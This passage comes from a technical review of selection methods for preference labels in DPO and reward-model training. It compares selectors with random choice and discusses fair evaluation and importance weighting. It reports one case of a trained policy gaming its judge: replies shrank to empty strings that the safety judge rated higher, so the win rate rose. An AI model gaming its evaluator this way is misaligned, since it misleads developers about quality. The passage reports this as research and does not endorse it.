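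DeltaQwen produced the best chatbot in the main comparison without asking the judge anything. Pairs with a large gap may be the most useful for DPO, but their winners are also the easiest for a developer to guess. The gain from DRTS may then come mostly from having a good and a bad reply to the same prompt, and only a little from the label. A high score for training value is therefore weak evidence that the judge's answer was worth collecting.

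For training reward models, however, DeltaQwen's data was much worse than randomly chosen data. Melikidze and colleagues attributed this to its lack of variety. DeltaQwen also did worse than random choice when they replaced DPO with IPO or SimPO, two related training methods.

### How far the gains extend

DRTS and DeltaUCB kept their advantage for the chatbot on three other sets of prompts. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from either selector produced a better chatbot than 60,000 random pairs. The reduction in data was smaller for reward models, because their scores rose gradually and leveled off only after about 40,000 pairs.

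The size of the advantage depended on the training method. The table gives the chatbot's gain after training on the full data.

| Training method | Random choice | DRTS | DeltaUCB | InfoMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.046 | +0.127 | +0.120 | +0.016 |
| IPO | +0.123 | +0.158 | +0.126 | −0.264 |
| SimPO | +0.166 | +0.181 | +0.175 | +0.013 |

With SimPO, DRTS scored 0.015 higher than random choice, which is no more than the standard deviation between repeated SimPO runs. Random choice with SimPO also produced a better chatbot than any selector did with DPO. A developer with plenty of labels might therefore gain more from changing the training method than from adding a selector. InfoMax with IPO reduced the chatbot's score on the mathematics benchmark from 76% to almost zero.

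The reward-model gains are less certain than the table of selectors suggests. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average reward-model gain was 0.277 with DRTS and 0.282 with DeltaUCB, about the same as the 0.278 from random choice. They had tuned each selector separately for chatbots and for reward models, so the repeats may have used settings meant for chatbots. This would not have affected random choice, which had no settings to tune. The average chatbot gains also fell in the repeats, to 0.114 with DRTS and 0.101 with DeltaUCB, but were still more than double the gain from random choice.

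The method needs fewer labels but more computation. Generating thirty replies to every prompt took about 600 GPU-hours, and the selection loop took 32. The extra computation is worthwhile if doctors or lawyers provide the labels, but much less so if a cheap judge model does.

### Choosing among the policy's own replies

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a selector adapted from the two-stage version of Muldrew and colleagues' selector. It keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, then selects the pairs of replies with the largest gap in implied reward. The current policy generates all the replies, so the pool changes as the policy learns.

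The study trained four policies with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters: Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. All labels came from models, not people. Some of these judges were reward models, which ranged from the weak DeBERTa to the strong Skywork and included Beaver, which specialises in safety. The others were three versions of GPT-5. The study ran each selector three times on each of 27 combinations of policy, task and judge.

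Oh and colleagues measured the win rate, or how often the judge preferred the trained policy's reply to one from the same model before DPO. They also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, to detect policies that had a high win rate but had lost general abilities.

Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations, and the selector in 10. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. With the GPT-5 judges, however, random choice had the higher average in all six combinations. When these judges labelled data for Qwen2.5-7B, the largest policy, random choice led to win rates of 53% to 58%, and the selector to 49% to 52%. A win rate of 50% means no improvement over the starting model, so training on the selected pairs produced almost no improvement.

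The selector was also slow. A full cycle of writing replies, choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds with it, compared with 9 seconds for random choice.

The best argument for the selector is that it sometimes prevented a collapse in the policy's abilities. The table shows cases on both sides.

| Task and judge | Policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, selector | Accuracy change, random (points) | Accuracy change, selector (points) |
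|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 55% | 76% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 79% | 97% | −12.35 | −0.39 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85% | 66% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Instructions, Skywork | Gemma-2B | 53% | 56% | −9.63 | −9.40 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 81% | 44% | +1.11 | −9.42 |

In one extreme collapse, with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the average reply shrank from 206 characters to zero by step 500, and all 16 sampled replies were empty. The win rate according to Beaver rose above 70%. The policy was gaming the judge that supplied the labels, not the selection score, and neither way of choosing pairs can correct a judge that scores empty replies higher.

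Oh and colleagues conclude that the selector may reduce variation between runs when the policy is fragile. The evidence for this is weak, because a few unlucky runs could account for the difference between the selector and random choice. The drop of 9.55 points has a standard deviation of 15.90, which would result if one of three runs lost about 28 points and the other two hardly changed. Across all 27 combinations, average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six cases with random choice and in three with the selector. In one of those three, it did not fall that far with random choice.

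They tested only one selector and no policy above 7 billion parameters. Their results are evidence against choosing by entropy and implied reward in this setting, not against selection in general.

### Why the results disagree

Melikidze and colleagues' new selectors and the one that Oh and colleagues tested all favour pairs of replies with a large predicted gap. Melikidze and colleagues' selectors clearly improved the chatbot, but the one that Oh and colleagues tested did not. A difference in the supply of replies is one plausible explanation.

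When thirty models of very different sizes answer the same prompt, some replies are much better than others. The judge's ratings differed by 0.96 on average in a random pair and by 3.32 between the best and worst replies, so a selector that finds the extremes can more than triple the contrast. DRTS came close to that maximum, with a gap of 2.78. Replies from a single policy are likely to be more alike. If none of them is bad, a large predicted gap may be mostly prediction error, and choosing the largest predicted gaps would favor pairs with such errors.

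One of Melikidze and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. They ran DRTS with replies from different groups of models.

| Models writing the replies | Gain for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| All 30 | +0.112 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | +0.090 |
| 15 smallest | +0.073 |
| 15 largest | +0.017 |

When the pool contained only large models, nearly all of the gain disappeared. But the experiment did not include random choice from the same groups, so how much of the selector's advantage over random choice disappeared is unknown. The experiment also used fifteen large models rather than one small policy. The explanation remains a hypothesis because neither study tested it directly by running the same selector and random choice on both kinds of pool.

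Muldrew and colleagues' results count against this explanation, or at least show that it is incomplete, because their policy also generated its own replies and the gap rule still helped. They used older and weaker models, which may produce more uneven replies. They also used at most 768 labels, compared with about 10,000 examples per task in the later study, and retrained the model from its starting point after every batch. Any of these differences could matter. Oh and colleagues favour the difference in models, arguing that modern models have already learned so much before DPO that almost any sample of their replies is good enough to steer them.

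DRTS and DeltaUCB take their predicted gaps from an ensemble that learns from the judge's labels and is separate from the chatbot. The selector that Oh and colleagues tested takes them from the chatbot's own implied reward, which measures how far training has already moved the chatbot towards one reply and away from another. If the chatbot drifts towards a habit such as long replies, this selector would therefore choose more pairs that differ in that habit, and a judge that overrates the habit would reinforce the drift. None of these experiments tested for this effect.

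The experiments also differ in how they choose prompts. Melikidze and colleagues' selectors pick one question for every prompt, so they cannot skip a topic. Discarding prompts with low entropy narrows the range of the training data, which may harm the policy in a way that a good choice of pairs does not make up for.

For reward models, variety in the data seems to matter more than the quality gap between the two replies. BAL-PM needed fewer human labels because it spread its questions across different prompts, random selection did well on RewardBench 2, and DeltaQwen's narrow data did badly. A reward model has to judge whatever replies it is given, including pairs of similar quality, while DPO needs clear examples of what to do more and less often.

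Only two of the studies, one by Gleave and Irving and one by Melo and colleagues, used human answers, and both measured the reward model. A model supplied the labels in every experiment that trained a chatbot. Melo and colleagues cite agreement rates of 60% to 75% between human annotators on this kind of data, so selectors that favour close pairs would probably do even worse with people than they did with the model judge. Selectors that favour large gaps would get more reliable answers, but a developer may not need to ask those questions.

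## Studies of which questions selectors prefer

Most of the experiments so far judged a selector by the model that its questions helped to train. This shows whether the selector beat random choice, but when it didn't, the result seldom shows why. A few groups also examined the selected questions and found many that people could not answer, or whose answers the model could not learn from.

### Images that nobody could read

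Settles uses a 1992 project by Lang and Baum as a warning, because its learner generated unreadable handwritten characters. Their earlier paper, *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, shows where such images come from. It builds a neural-network classifier by asking about points that lie between known examples.

1. The program takes one example from each of two classes. Somewhere on the straight line between them, the correct answer changes.
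2. It asks about the midpoint of the line.
3. It keeps the half whose ends still have different answers, asks about the midpoint of that half, and continues.

Each answer halves the interval, so ten answers locate the boundary to within 1/1,024 of the original interval. With another program supplying the answers, the question-asking method reached 99% accuracy on two test problems in an hour and a half. Standard training on the same problems was stuck at 90% of the training data after 150 hours of computing.

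If the two examples are pictures of a 5 and a 7, however, the midpoint is a blend of both, and every later question is another blend, closer to the point where the answer changes. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) reports that a typical question in the 1992 project showed a random-looking blur of this kind. People's answers were so inconsistent that the project failed. The paper adds that people are usually inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends, so the method's questions fell where human answers are least reliable. The method also had no way to recover from a mistake. If the first answer is wrong, the search discards the half that contains the boundary, and later correct answers only lead it back to the first midpoint.

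Angluin and colleagues propose letting people answer "I don't know" and allowing the finished classifier to label those items either way. They study the worst case, in which an adversary decides which questions get bad answers and repeating a question always brings the same reply. Wrong answers are at least as harmful as missing ones, and for some learning problems they greatly increase the number of questions needed. Many of the proofs assume a teacher who can also check a finished classifier and point out an error, which a developer with paid annotators does not have. The results still give some support for letting annotators reject a comparison, as Christiano and colleagues did, although a rejected question uses up the annotator's time.

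Generated questions can work well when no person has to recognise them. Settles describes a 2004 system that designed experiments on yeast and had a laboratory robot carry them out. Each question was a mixture of chemicals and a mutant strain, and the answer was whether the strain grew, which could be determined however odd the mixture was. The system's materials cost a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as choosing experiments at random.

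### Pairs that people could not tell apart

Robots that learn from preference comparisons can also choose questions that people can't answer reliably. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues imagine a household robot learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, at some speed between 0 and 10 metres per second. The robot could ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would rule out half of the possible speeds, but the person can't see the difference between the two.

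The criterion behind this question is volume removal, a popular one in robotics, which aims to eliminate as many candidate reward functions as possible. For a choice between two clips, the sampled version of the score comes to

1 − p̄² − (1 − p̄)²

where p̄ is the probability that the first clip wins, averaged over the reward functions that are still plausible. The score peaks at 0.5 when p̄ is 50%. Two identical clips always have a p̄ of 50%, so no question can score higher than showing the person the same clip twice. Bıyık and colleagues prove the same result for any number of options. They conclude that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best question usually gets stuck at some other question first. A better optimiser would make the questions worse.

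Volume removal has the same weakness as predictive entropy because both depend only on the average prediction. Information gain gives identical clips a score of zero. To see the difference, suppose the person's preferred speed is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, each metre per second away from it reduces the reward by one unit, and answers follow the Bradley–Terry model.

| Speeds compared (m/s) | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
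|---|---|---|
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| 2.5 and 7.5 | 0.5 | 0.74 |

Volume removal rates the two questions as equally good, although the second provides about a hundred times as much information.

The researchers acknowledge that this advantage depends on an accurate model of the person. If the robot assumed a near-perfect annotator, with a reliability β of 50 instead of 1, both questions would appear to provide almost 1 bit of information, and information gain would no longer lead the robot to avoid the impossible one.

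An "about equal" button only partly repairs volume removal. In the researchers' model, at the setting they used, a person shown two identical clips presses the button 46% of the time and picks each clip 27% of the time. With three possible answers, identical clips no longer get the maximum score of 0.67, but they still get 0.64. In simulations of four robot tasks, the button helped volume removal, but learning was faster with information gain, with or without the button. Simulated users also made fewer mistakes on information-gain questions than on volume-removal ones, though only slightly fewer than on random ones.

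Bıyık and colleagues then tested both criteria on people. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and twelve answered questions about a real robot arm. In each task, participants saw 15 questions from each criterion in random order, without knowing which was which. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs that they could not tell apart, a difference that was significant for the car (p < 0.05) and the tossing robot (p < 0.005). In the two simulated tasks, participants also compared the behaviour learned from each set of answers, and in both they preferred the behaviour learned from the information-gain questions (p < 0.05).

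The study with people is good evidence against volume removal, but it had no random baseline, so it doesn't show that information gain beats random questions when people answer. A follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), reports the same advantage over volume removal, using the same tasks and the same 15 questions per criterion.

A designer can also subtract a penalty for difficulty from each question's score. One penalty that Bıyık and colleagues tried is lower for pairs of clips that differ mainly in one respect, which should be easier to interpret. They prove that the robot should stop asking once every question's penalty exceeds the value of its information, because later questions cannot be expected to do better.

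### Questions that the model could not learn

A selector can choose questions that help the model little, even when people answer all of them easily. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) compared random choice with selectors based on uncertainty, disagreement and diversity in visual question answering, where a model answers written questions about pictures. They used five models and four datasets with stored answers. Selectors did slightly better than random choice in a few cases, but none did better overall, and on a small dataset about sports the selectors made a large pretrained model worse.

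A model trained on 200,000 questions from the main dataset, VQA-2, gained only 2% in accuracy when the remaining 200,000 were added.

To find out what the selectors were choosing, Karamcheti and colleagues used a dataset map. They trained a model on the whole pool and, after each pass through the data, recorded the probability it gave to the correct answer for every question. The average of a question's probabilities measures the model's confidence, and their spread measures how much that confidence varied during training. For example, probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 show that the model learned the question during training, while 0.03, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.04 show that it never did, even though it was trained on the correct answer.

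Between 25% and 30% of the questions were of this last kind. Researchers had attributed such items in other datasets to labelling errors, but errors were too rare here to explain so many. Karamcheti and colleagues examined a random sample of 100, and every one belonged to a recognisable group. In VQA-2, the questions required reading text in the picture or knowledge from outside it. In GQA, whose questions are automatically generated, they were ambiguous or took several steps of reasoning. The researchers call them collective outliers because they differ from the rest of the data but resemble one another.

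The selectors first chose large numbers of questions whose average confidence was below 0.25, and moved on to easier ones only as these ran low. Random selection drew each kind of question in proportion to its share of the pool, so it reached the learnable questions sooner.

Every type of score failed, for somewhat different reasons. Uncertainty scores for the outliers were high because the model could not predict the answers. Disagreement scores were high because versions of the same network with different parts switched off made different guesses. A diversity selector picks whatever looks least like the labelled data. The model never learned to represent the outliers properly, so they kept looking unfamiliar however many the selector had already chosen.

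Some of these questions contain irreducible noise. "What is on the shelf?" has several correct answers if the shelf holds several objects, and the dataset stores only one. But "What is the first word on the black car?" has a definite answer that anyone who can see the picture can give. The model remains uncertain only because it cannot read, and a model that could read would learn from the answer. Whether more answers will reduce uncertainty therefore depends on the model as well as the question, and none of these scores includes an estimate of what the model can learn.

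To test whether the outliers were responsible, Karamcheti and colleagues multiplied each question's confidence by its variability and deleted the questions with the lowest products. When they deleted half the pool, the selectors were up to two or three times as efficient as random choice. The improvement was smaller when they deleted 25%, and smaller still at 10%. This supports their explanation, but deleting half the pool doesn't isolate the effect of the outliers. If outliers made up at most 30% of the pool, at least two fifths of the questions in the deleted half were not outliers. Some were probably very easy questions, since a question that the model always gets right also has low variability.

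Developers cannot use this procedure to save labels, because drawing the map required labels for the whole pool. Deleting the outliers also leaves the model unable to handle such questions when users ask them. Karamcheti and colleagues suggest redrawing the map after each round from the labels collected so far, and training a classifier to recognise unlearnable questions, but they did not test either idea.

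### Stranger questions from stronger search

In all of these cases, the score counted uncertainty that the answers would not remove. Questions with this kind of uncertainty may be rare, but a thorough search will find them. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is a pair that nobody can judge, and the score ranks those pairs above all others. A selector that takes the highest-scoring of ten random candidates picks such a pair about 1% of the time. With 100 candidates the figure is about 10%, with 1,000 it is 63%, and with 10,000 it is almost 100%.

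A fixed pool limits the damage because 28,000 candidates would contain only about 28 of these pairs. Even if the selector chose all of them, a batch of 500 would still have room for 472 others. A generator has no such limit, since it can write one of these pairs every time.

Settles expected that, for language models, a generator might produce streams of gibberish. A milder form of this problem can appear when a selector chooses from a pool of ordinary replies. Melikidze and colleagues' InfoMax selector, for example, favoured the erratic replies of small, old models. Attackers can exploit such preferences, and Zhi and colleagues showed with image data that an attacker can craft inputs that an uncertainty-based selector will favour.

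The clearest evidence about the strength of the search comes from a method that lets the designer adjust it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, generate behaviour that no agent has carried out and ask a user about it. They first train a model of the environment on random actions, so that it can predict what each action leads to. The program then searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

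J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here J is an acquisition function, and p(τ) is how likely the trajectory is according to the model of the environment. The constant λ sets the weight given to realism. The user labels each step of the trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral, and four neural networks learn to predict the labels. The search then repeats with the updated networks.

Reddy and colleagues use four acquisition functions and generate a separate trajectory for each. The last column of the table describes the trajectories each function produced in a car-racing game when they had to be realistic.

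| What J rewards | Purpose | Behaviour shown to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between the networks | Find labels that would change the predictions | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| High predicted reward | Expose behaviour that the networks overrate | The car follows the road and makes a turn |
| Low predicted reward | Collect examples of unsafe behaviour | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
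| Distance from earlier examples | Add variety, especially early on | The car stays still |

Asking about invented behaviour can be very useful. In a navigation task, agents trained in one corner of a square and were tested in the opposite corner, next to a trap. Agents trained only with questions about behaviour from the training environment never learned about the trap and failed in 75% of tests. The agent trained with questions about invented behaviour never entered it. Early in training, the search for high predicted reward also led to an empty area beyond the goal, where the networks wrongly predicted more reward. The user's "neutral" labels corrected this error before any agent could exploit it. However, Reddy and colleagues chose the two corners to favour their method. When the test conditions matched those in training, it did no better than asking about real behaviour, and sometimes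 did worse.

Without the pressure towards realism, the trajectories scored higher on the acquisition functions but looked less like driving. Those optimized for novelty went into the blank white space beyond the edge of the map. Many trajectories were incomprehensible even with a high λ, so the researchers added stronger constraints, such as starting every trajectory from a situation that had actually occurred. In the racing game, the strictest setting also produced the best agent. An intermediate setting worked best for classifying handwritten digits, and the navigation task needed λ = 0 because the agent would not ordinarily reach the trap.

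This method's disagreement score is the average divergence of each network's prediction from the mean prediction, which algebraically equals the information gain of an ensemble. But the four networks trained on the same labels and differed only in their random seeds, so they could disagree by chance on images unlike any they had seen. If the user then guessed the label, training on it would make the networks agree on that guess.

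The experiments could not measure that drawback because a program simulated the user. In the digits task, it labelled each image by finding the most similar images in the labelled data, so it would classify a grainy blur as easily as a clear 7. The novelty search produced grainy, repetitive digits, and after enough questions the classifier learned better without them. The best λ for digits would probably be higher if people answered the questions.

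## How selection quality is measured and audited

In many of these experiments, simulated annotators gave clear answers to questions that would have baffled people. This is one of several ways a test can make a selector look better than it is. A fair test compares the selector with random choice and gives neither an advantage. The developer also has to keep checking the selector after the test, because the policy and the reward model change during use.

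### What a fair comparison needs

The random baseline should be tuned as thoroughly as the selector. If a developer tries ten settings for the selector, keeps the best one, and runs random choice once with default settings, the selector may well score higher even if it is no better than random choice.

Comparing selection with a weak baseline can also make it appear to save more than it does. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) used a predictive model to choose whom to survey about Joe Biden's political messaging after the 2020 election. This method needed over 85% fewer answers than an ordinary random survey with the same precision, but only about 25% fewer than a random survey that used the model's predictions for everyone who was not asked. If the ordinary survey needs 100 answers, the random survey with predictions needs about 20 and the selective one about 15. Most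 of the saving therefore came from the predictions, which a developer can use without selecting whom to ask.

In another of their experiments, the model started with only ten labelled examples. The selective survey retrained it after every 100 answers, while the random survey kept the original model throughout. The selective survey needed around 30% fewer answers, but the result doesn't show how much of that reduction came from selection and how much from retraining.

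The two methods should also be compared at the same total cost. A selector that needs 30% fewer answers but picks questions that take 50% longer to answer uses 5% more of the annotators' time (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). Computation adds to the total cost.

Detecting a small difference between selection methods takes many runs. Suppose a chatbot's score has a standard deviation of 1 point between runs that differ only in their random seed. With three runs per method, the difference between two methods' average scores has a standard error of 0.8 points, so a real gain of 1 point would often go unnoticed. The standard error falls to 0.5 points with eight runs each and to 0.25 with 32. Desreumaux and Lemaire ran each method 25 times per dataset. Within each run, they gave all the methods the same starting items, so a lucky start helped every method equally.

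The measure of success should be one that the selector was not trained to improve. Several common measures can improve although the answers have become no more useful:

| Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Lower uncertainty or disagreement in the reward model | The models may have come to agree on a guess |
| Accuracy on the selected questions | The selector may have picked easier questions |
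| Number of answers needed | Each answer may take longer, and selection may use more computation |
| Accuracy over all cases | A model can score well while ignoring rare cases |
| Win rate according to the judge that supplied the labels | The policy may have learned the judge's tastes instead of people's |

Desreumaux and Lemaire's results show how misleading overall accuracy can be. On 5 of their 20 datasets, always predicting the more common class would have scored higher than a random forest trained with any of the three selection methods. On one of these, an ozone-level dataset, it would have scored 97.1, while the forest trained with the best selection method scored 96.9. Similarly, a reward model that never detects dangerous replies could have high overall accuracy if only 1% of replies are dangerous.

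The test also needs real annotators, because selection changes the questions they see. Stored labels cannot show whether people get slower or less accurate when most of their questions are difficult. A developer can test this by giving the same people random and selected questions in a mixed order, without telling them which are which, and recording how long each answer takes.

### How consistent the gains are

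Developers usually have to choose a selector before they know how well it will work on their data. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) tested how risky this is on four text-classification datasets: film reviews, product reviews, questions sorted by topic, and statements to label as subjective or objective. They used a support vector machine (here a simple linear model) and two kinds of neural network as classifiers.

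Lowell and colleagues hid the stored labels and revealed each one when a selector picked its example. The selectors picked examples by uncertainty, by disagreement within a committee of models or, for the neural networks only, by disagreement between versions of one network with different parts switched off. The researchers compared results after labelling 10% and 20% of the pool, averaged over ten runs.

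The selectors beat random choice in 39 of 64 comparisons, or 60.9%. They won all 16 comparisons on the dataset of subjective and objective statements, but only 23 of 48 on the other three datasets. The largest gain was 3.7 percentage points of accuracy, and the largest loss was 8.1.

Picking the best selector afterwards gives a more favourable figure. At least one selector beat random choice in 75% of the combinations of dataset, classifier and training-set size, but luck alone would produce almost the same result. If three selectors have no effect, random choice will score highest of the four methods a quarter of the time, so at least one selector will beat it 75% of the time. For the support vector machine, which had only two selectors available, the figure expected from luck is 67%, which brings the average over all the combinations to 72%.

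Selection was more reliable for named entity recognition, the task of marking names in text. It beat random choice in every comparison on two datasets, by up to 1.7 points of F1. Lowell and colleagues did not try the committee selector on the larger dataset, because training a committee on it was impractical. The selectors may therefore suit some tasks much better than others, but Lowell and colleagues found no way to tell in advance which ones. Minor decisions could also change the results. At first they could not reproduce the findings of a similar study, and much of the difference came from using a different standard set of word representations.

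### Training a different model on the selected data

Labelled data often outlasts the model that helped choose it. A developer who pays for 10,000 comparisons this year will probably want to use them for next year's reward model too. Lowell and colleagues therefore trained each classifier on data selected for a different one.

In text classification, data chosen for one model and used to train another beat random data in only 48 of 128 comparisons (37.5%). In the worst case, one of the neural networks classified product reviews with 65.2% accuracy after training on data chosen for the other, compared with 74.1% after training on the same amount of random data. In named entity recognition, the transferred data beat random data in every comparison except one tie.

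An uncertainty-based selector chooses data that one model is uncertain about, and another model may be uncertain about different data. This is a plausible reason for the losses, though the study did not establish the cause. The researchers did compare the neural networks' internal representations of the test documents, and found little difference between networks trained on data chosen for them and networks trained on data chosen for another model.

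These classifiers are much smaller than today's reward models, and none of them learned from preference comparisons. The risk may still apply, since Melikidze and colleagues found that one selector's data produced a good chatbot with DPO but did worse than random data with two related training methods. A developer who expects to reuse the data can reduce the risk by choosing part of it at random.

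Lowell and colleagues point out that checking a selector during a real project requires a large random sample for comparison, and collecting one defeats the purpose of selection. An early comparison can also mislead, because the selector may outperform random sampling at first and lose that lead later, as happened in some of their experiments.

### Correcting for how the questions were chosen

Measuring a model's error rate takes far fewer answers than training a rival model, but selection can distort this measurement too. Suppose a developer wants to know how many of a chatbot's 1,000 replies contain a factual error. A filter has flagged 100 of them. Errors appear in 30% of the flagged replies and 2% of the other 900. Annotators check all the flagged replies and a random tenth of the rest.

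| Group | Replies | Errors | Replies checked | Errors found on average | Weight | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Unflagged | 900 | 18 | 90 | 1.8 | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 48 | 190 | 31.8 | | 48 |

On average, the annotators find errors in 31.8 of the 190 replies they check, or 16.7%. The true error rate is 48 in 1,000, or 4.8%. The simple average is too high because more than half of the checked replies come from a group that makes up a tenth of all replies.

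Importance weighting corrects this by dividing each result by the chance that the selector would ask about that item:

estimated rate = (1/N) · Σ over checked items of yᵢ/πᵢ

Here N is the number of items in the pool, yᵢ is 1 if item i contains an error and 0 if it doesn't, and πᵢ is the chance of checking it. An unflagged reply has a one in ten chance of being checked, so each one checked counts as ten. The weighted total is 30 + 18 = 48, which gives the correct error rate of 4.8%.

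The estimate is correct only on average. Each error that the annotators find among the unflagged replies adds one percentage point to the estimate, and there is a 15% chance that they find none and estimate 3%. The standard deviation is 1.3 points, only slightly lower than the 1.4 points from checking 190 replies chosen at random.

Checking fewer of the flagged replies would give a better estimate of the rate. Zrnic and Candès prove that the chance of asking about an item should be proportional to the typical size of the prediction error for items like it. If the prediction for each reply is its group's error rate, a flagged reply should be about 3.3 times as likely to be checked as an unflagged one, rather than ten times. Checking 51 flagged and 139 unflagged replies would reduce the standard deviation to 1.1 points. A developer who wants to find and fix as many errors as possible should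 still check all the flagged replies.

### When weighting is possible

Weighting works only if every item had some chance of selection. If the annotators had checked no unflagged replies, the weighted estimate would have been 3%, and no weight could have accounted for the 18 errors among them.

This rules out weighting for the most common kind of selector, which takes the highest-scoring questions and gives the rest no chance of being chosen. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) describes two ways to adapt such selectors. One turns the scores into probabilities, so that high-scoring questions are more likely but not certain to be chosen. The other picks a question at random some of the time and otherwise picks by score.

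In the chatbot pipeline described at the start, the developer could choose 50 of the 500 pairs in each batch at random. A pair with a low score would then have about a 50 in 28,000 chance of being chosen, and its answer would get a weight of about 560. This would make weighting possible, but a single such answer could change the estimate a great deal.

The weights are more complicated when the selector picks questions one at a time and never repeats one. A weight based on the current chance of selection accounts only for the questions still in the pool, and leaves out those that people have already answered. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the following weight removes the bias:

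v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

N is the size of the pool, M is the total number of questions asked, m is this question's position in the order asked, and q is its chance of being picked at that point. Random choice among the N − m + 1 remaining questions makes q equal to 1/(N − m + 1), so every weight is 1. If the selector will ask 190 questions from a pool of 1,000, the first question has a weight of 0.46 if it was three times as likely to be picked as under random choice, and 2.6 if it was a third as likely.

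Researchers have often ignored this bias. Farquhar and colleagues looked at 15 highly cited papers on selecting images for neural networks. Only two mentioned the bias, and neither corrected it.

### Weights in training

The same weights can also be used in training, so that each answer counts in proportion to how many similar questions it represents. Farquhar and colleagues found that this helped a linear model but not neural networks. When they fitted a straight line to curved data, the unweighted line followed the unusual points that the selector favoured, while the weighted line was close to the one that all the data would have given. Weighting had little effect on neural networks trained to recognise digits and clothing, or made them slightly worse, even though it removed the bias from the estimates.

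They attribute this to two biases that partly cancel. A flexible network fits its training examples too closely, so its errors are smaller on them than on new data. A selector that favours hard examples makes the training errors larger. Weighting removes only the second bias. The measurements fit this account, because overfitting was small for the linear model, while for the networks it was at least as large as the selection bias and in the opposite direction.

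The networks had about 80,000 parameters, so the finding may not extend to large reward models. But reward models are also flexible enough to overfit, and developers have no strong reason to expect weighting to improve their training. This problem doesn't arise when a finished model is tested on questions that played no part in its training. Farquhar and colleagues recommend weighting in that case, since it takes little effort and usually helps.

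### Adding a model's predictions

The estimator that Zrnic and Candès used for their survey combines weighting with predictions:

estimate = (1/n) · Σ over all items of [f(xᵢ) + (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) · ξᵢ/πᵢ]

Here n is the number of items, f(xᵢ) is the model's prediction for item i, and ξᵢ is 1 if somebody checked the item and 0 otherwise. The first part uses the predictions for all items, and the second part corrects them with the weighted prediction errors on the checked items. In the chatbot example, suppose the model predicts an error rate of 30% for flagged replies and zero for unflagged ones. The predictions add up to 30 errors. The corrections add 18 on average, because each error found among the unflagged replies counts ten times. The estimate is again 4.8%, even though the model was wrong about the unflagged replies.

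Bad predictions therefore do not bias the estimate, but they can make it very imprecise. An item's contribution to the variance includes the squared prediction error multiplied by 1/π − 1, where π is the item's chance of selection. That factor is 1 when π is 50% and 99 when π is 1%. Items that the model is confidently wrong about add the most variance, because a selector based on uncertainty rarely selects them.

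Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) demonstrated this with the same kind of survey data in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*. They trained the predictive model on a small dataset, which made its uncertainty estimates poor. Selecting people by uncertainty then gave less precise results than choosing them at random, and the precision varied more between trials. The confidence intervals were wider but still contained the true value about 90% of the time, as intended.

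The remedy is to mix the selector's probabilities with equal ones. In the chatbot example, random choice would give every reply a 19% chance. If the selector's probabilities make up half the mixture, every reply has at least a 9.5% chance, and no weight exceeds 10.5. Li and colleagues estimate how large the model's errors are and choose the mixture that should give the lowest variance. They also allow for errors in these estimates, which moves the mixture closer to random choice. In the survey experiment, the mixture outperformed both the selector alone and random choice. They prove that the best mixture is never worse than either, but the proof applies to large samples and assumes that the developer can estimate the best mixture accurately.

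In the sequential version of Zrnic and Candès' method, items arrive in a fixed order, and the selector can't return to one it has skipped. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lets the selector choose any remaining item at each step and update the model as answers arrive. On eight datasets, this was more efficient than the sequential method in the vast majority of settings, but simpler methods, including random sampling, sometimes did better. One difficulty is that good selection depends on knowing where the model's errors are, and early on there are too few answers to tell.

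Wu and colleagues found that their standard formula sometimes underestimated the variance when the budget was small, which made the confidence intervals too narrow, so they added a correction. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extends weighting to statistics that average over pairs or larger groups of items, such as how often a model ranks two items in the right order.

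Weighting corrects only for which questions people receive. If annotators share a misconception, the weighted estimate will contain it too. Skipped questions can also bias the estimate, because the recorded chance of selection is no longer the chance of getting an answer. If annotators decline to judge half of the 30 flagged replies that contain errors, and the developer drops those replies, the weighted total falls from 48 errors to 33.

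### Random audits

The simplest check on a selector is to set aside part of the label budget for questions chosen at random. Every question has the same chance of being chosen, so the results need no weights. The developer should keep these answers out of training until the check is done, and draw a new sample after each round because the policy's replies will have changed.

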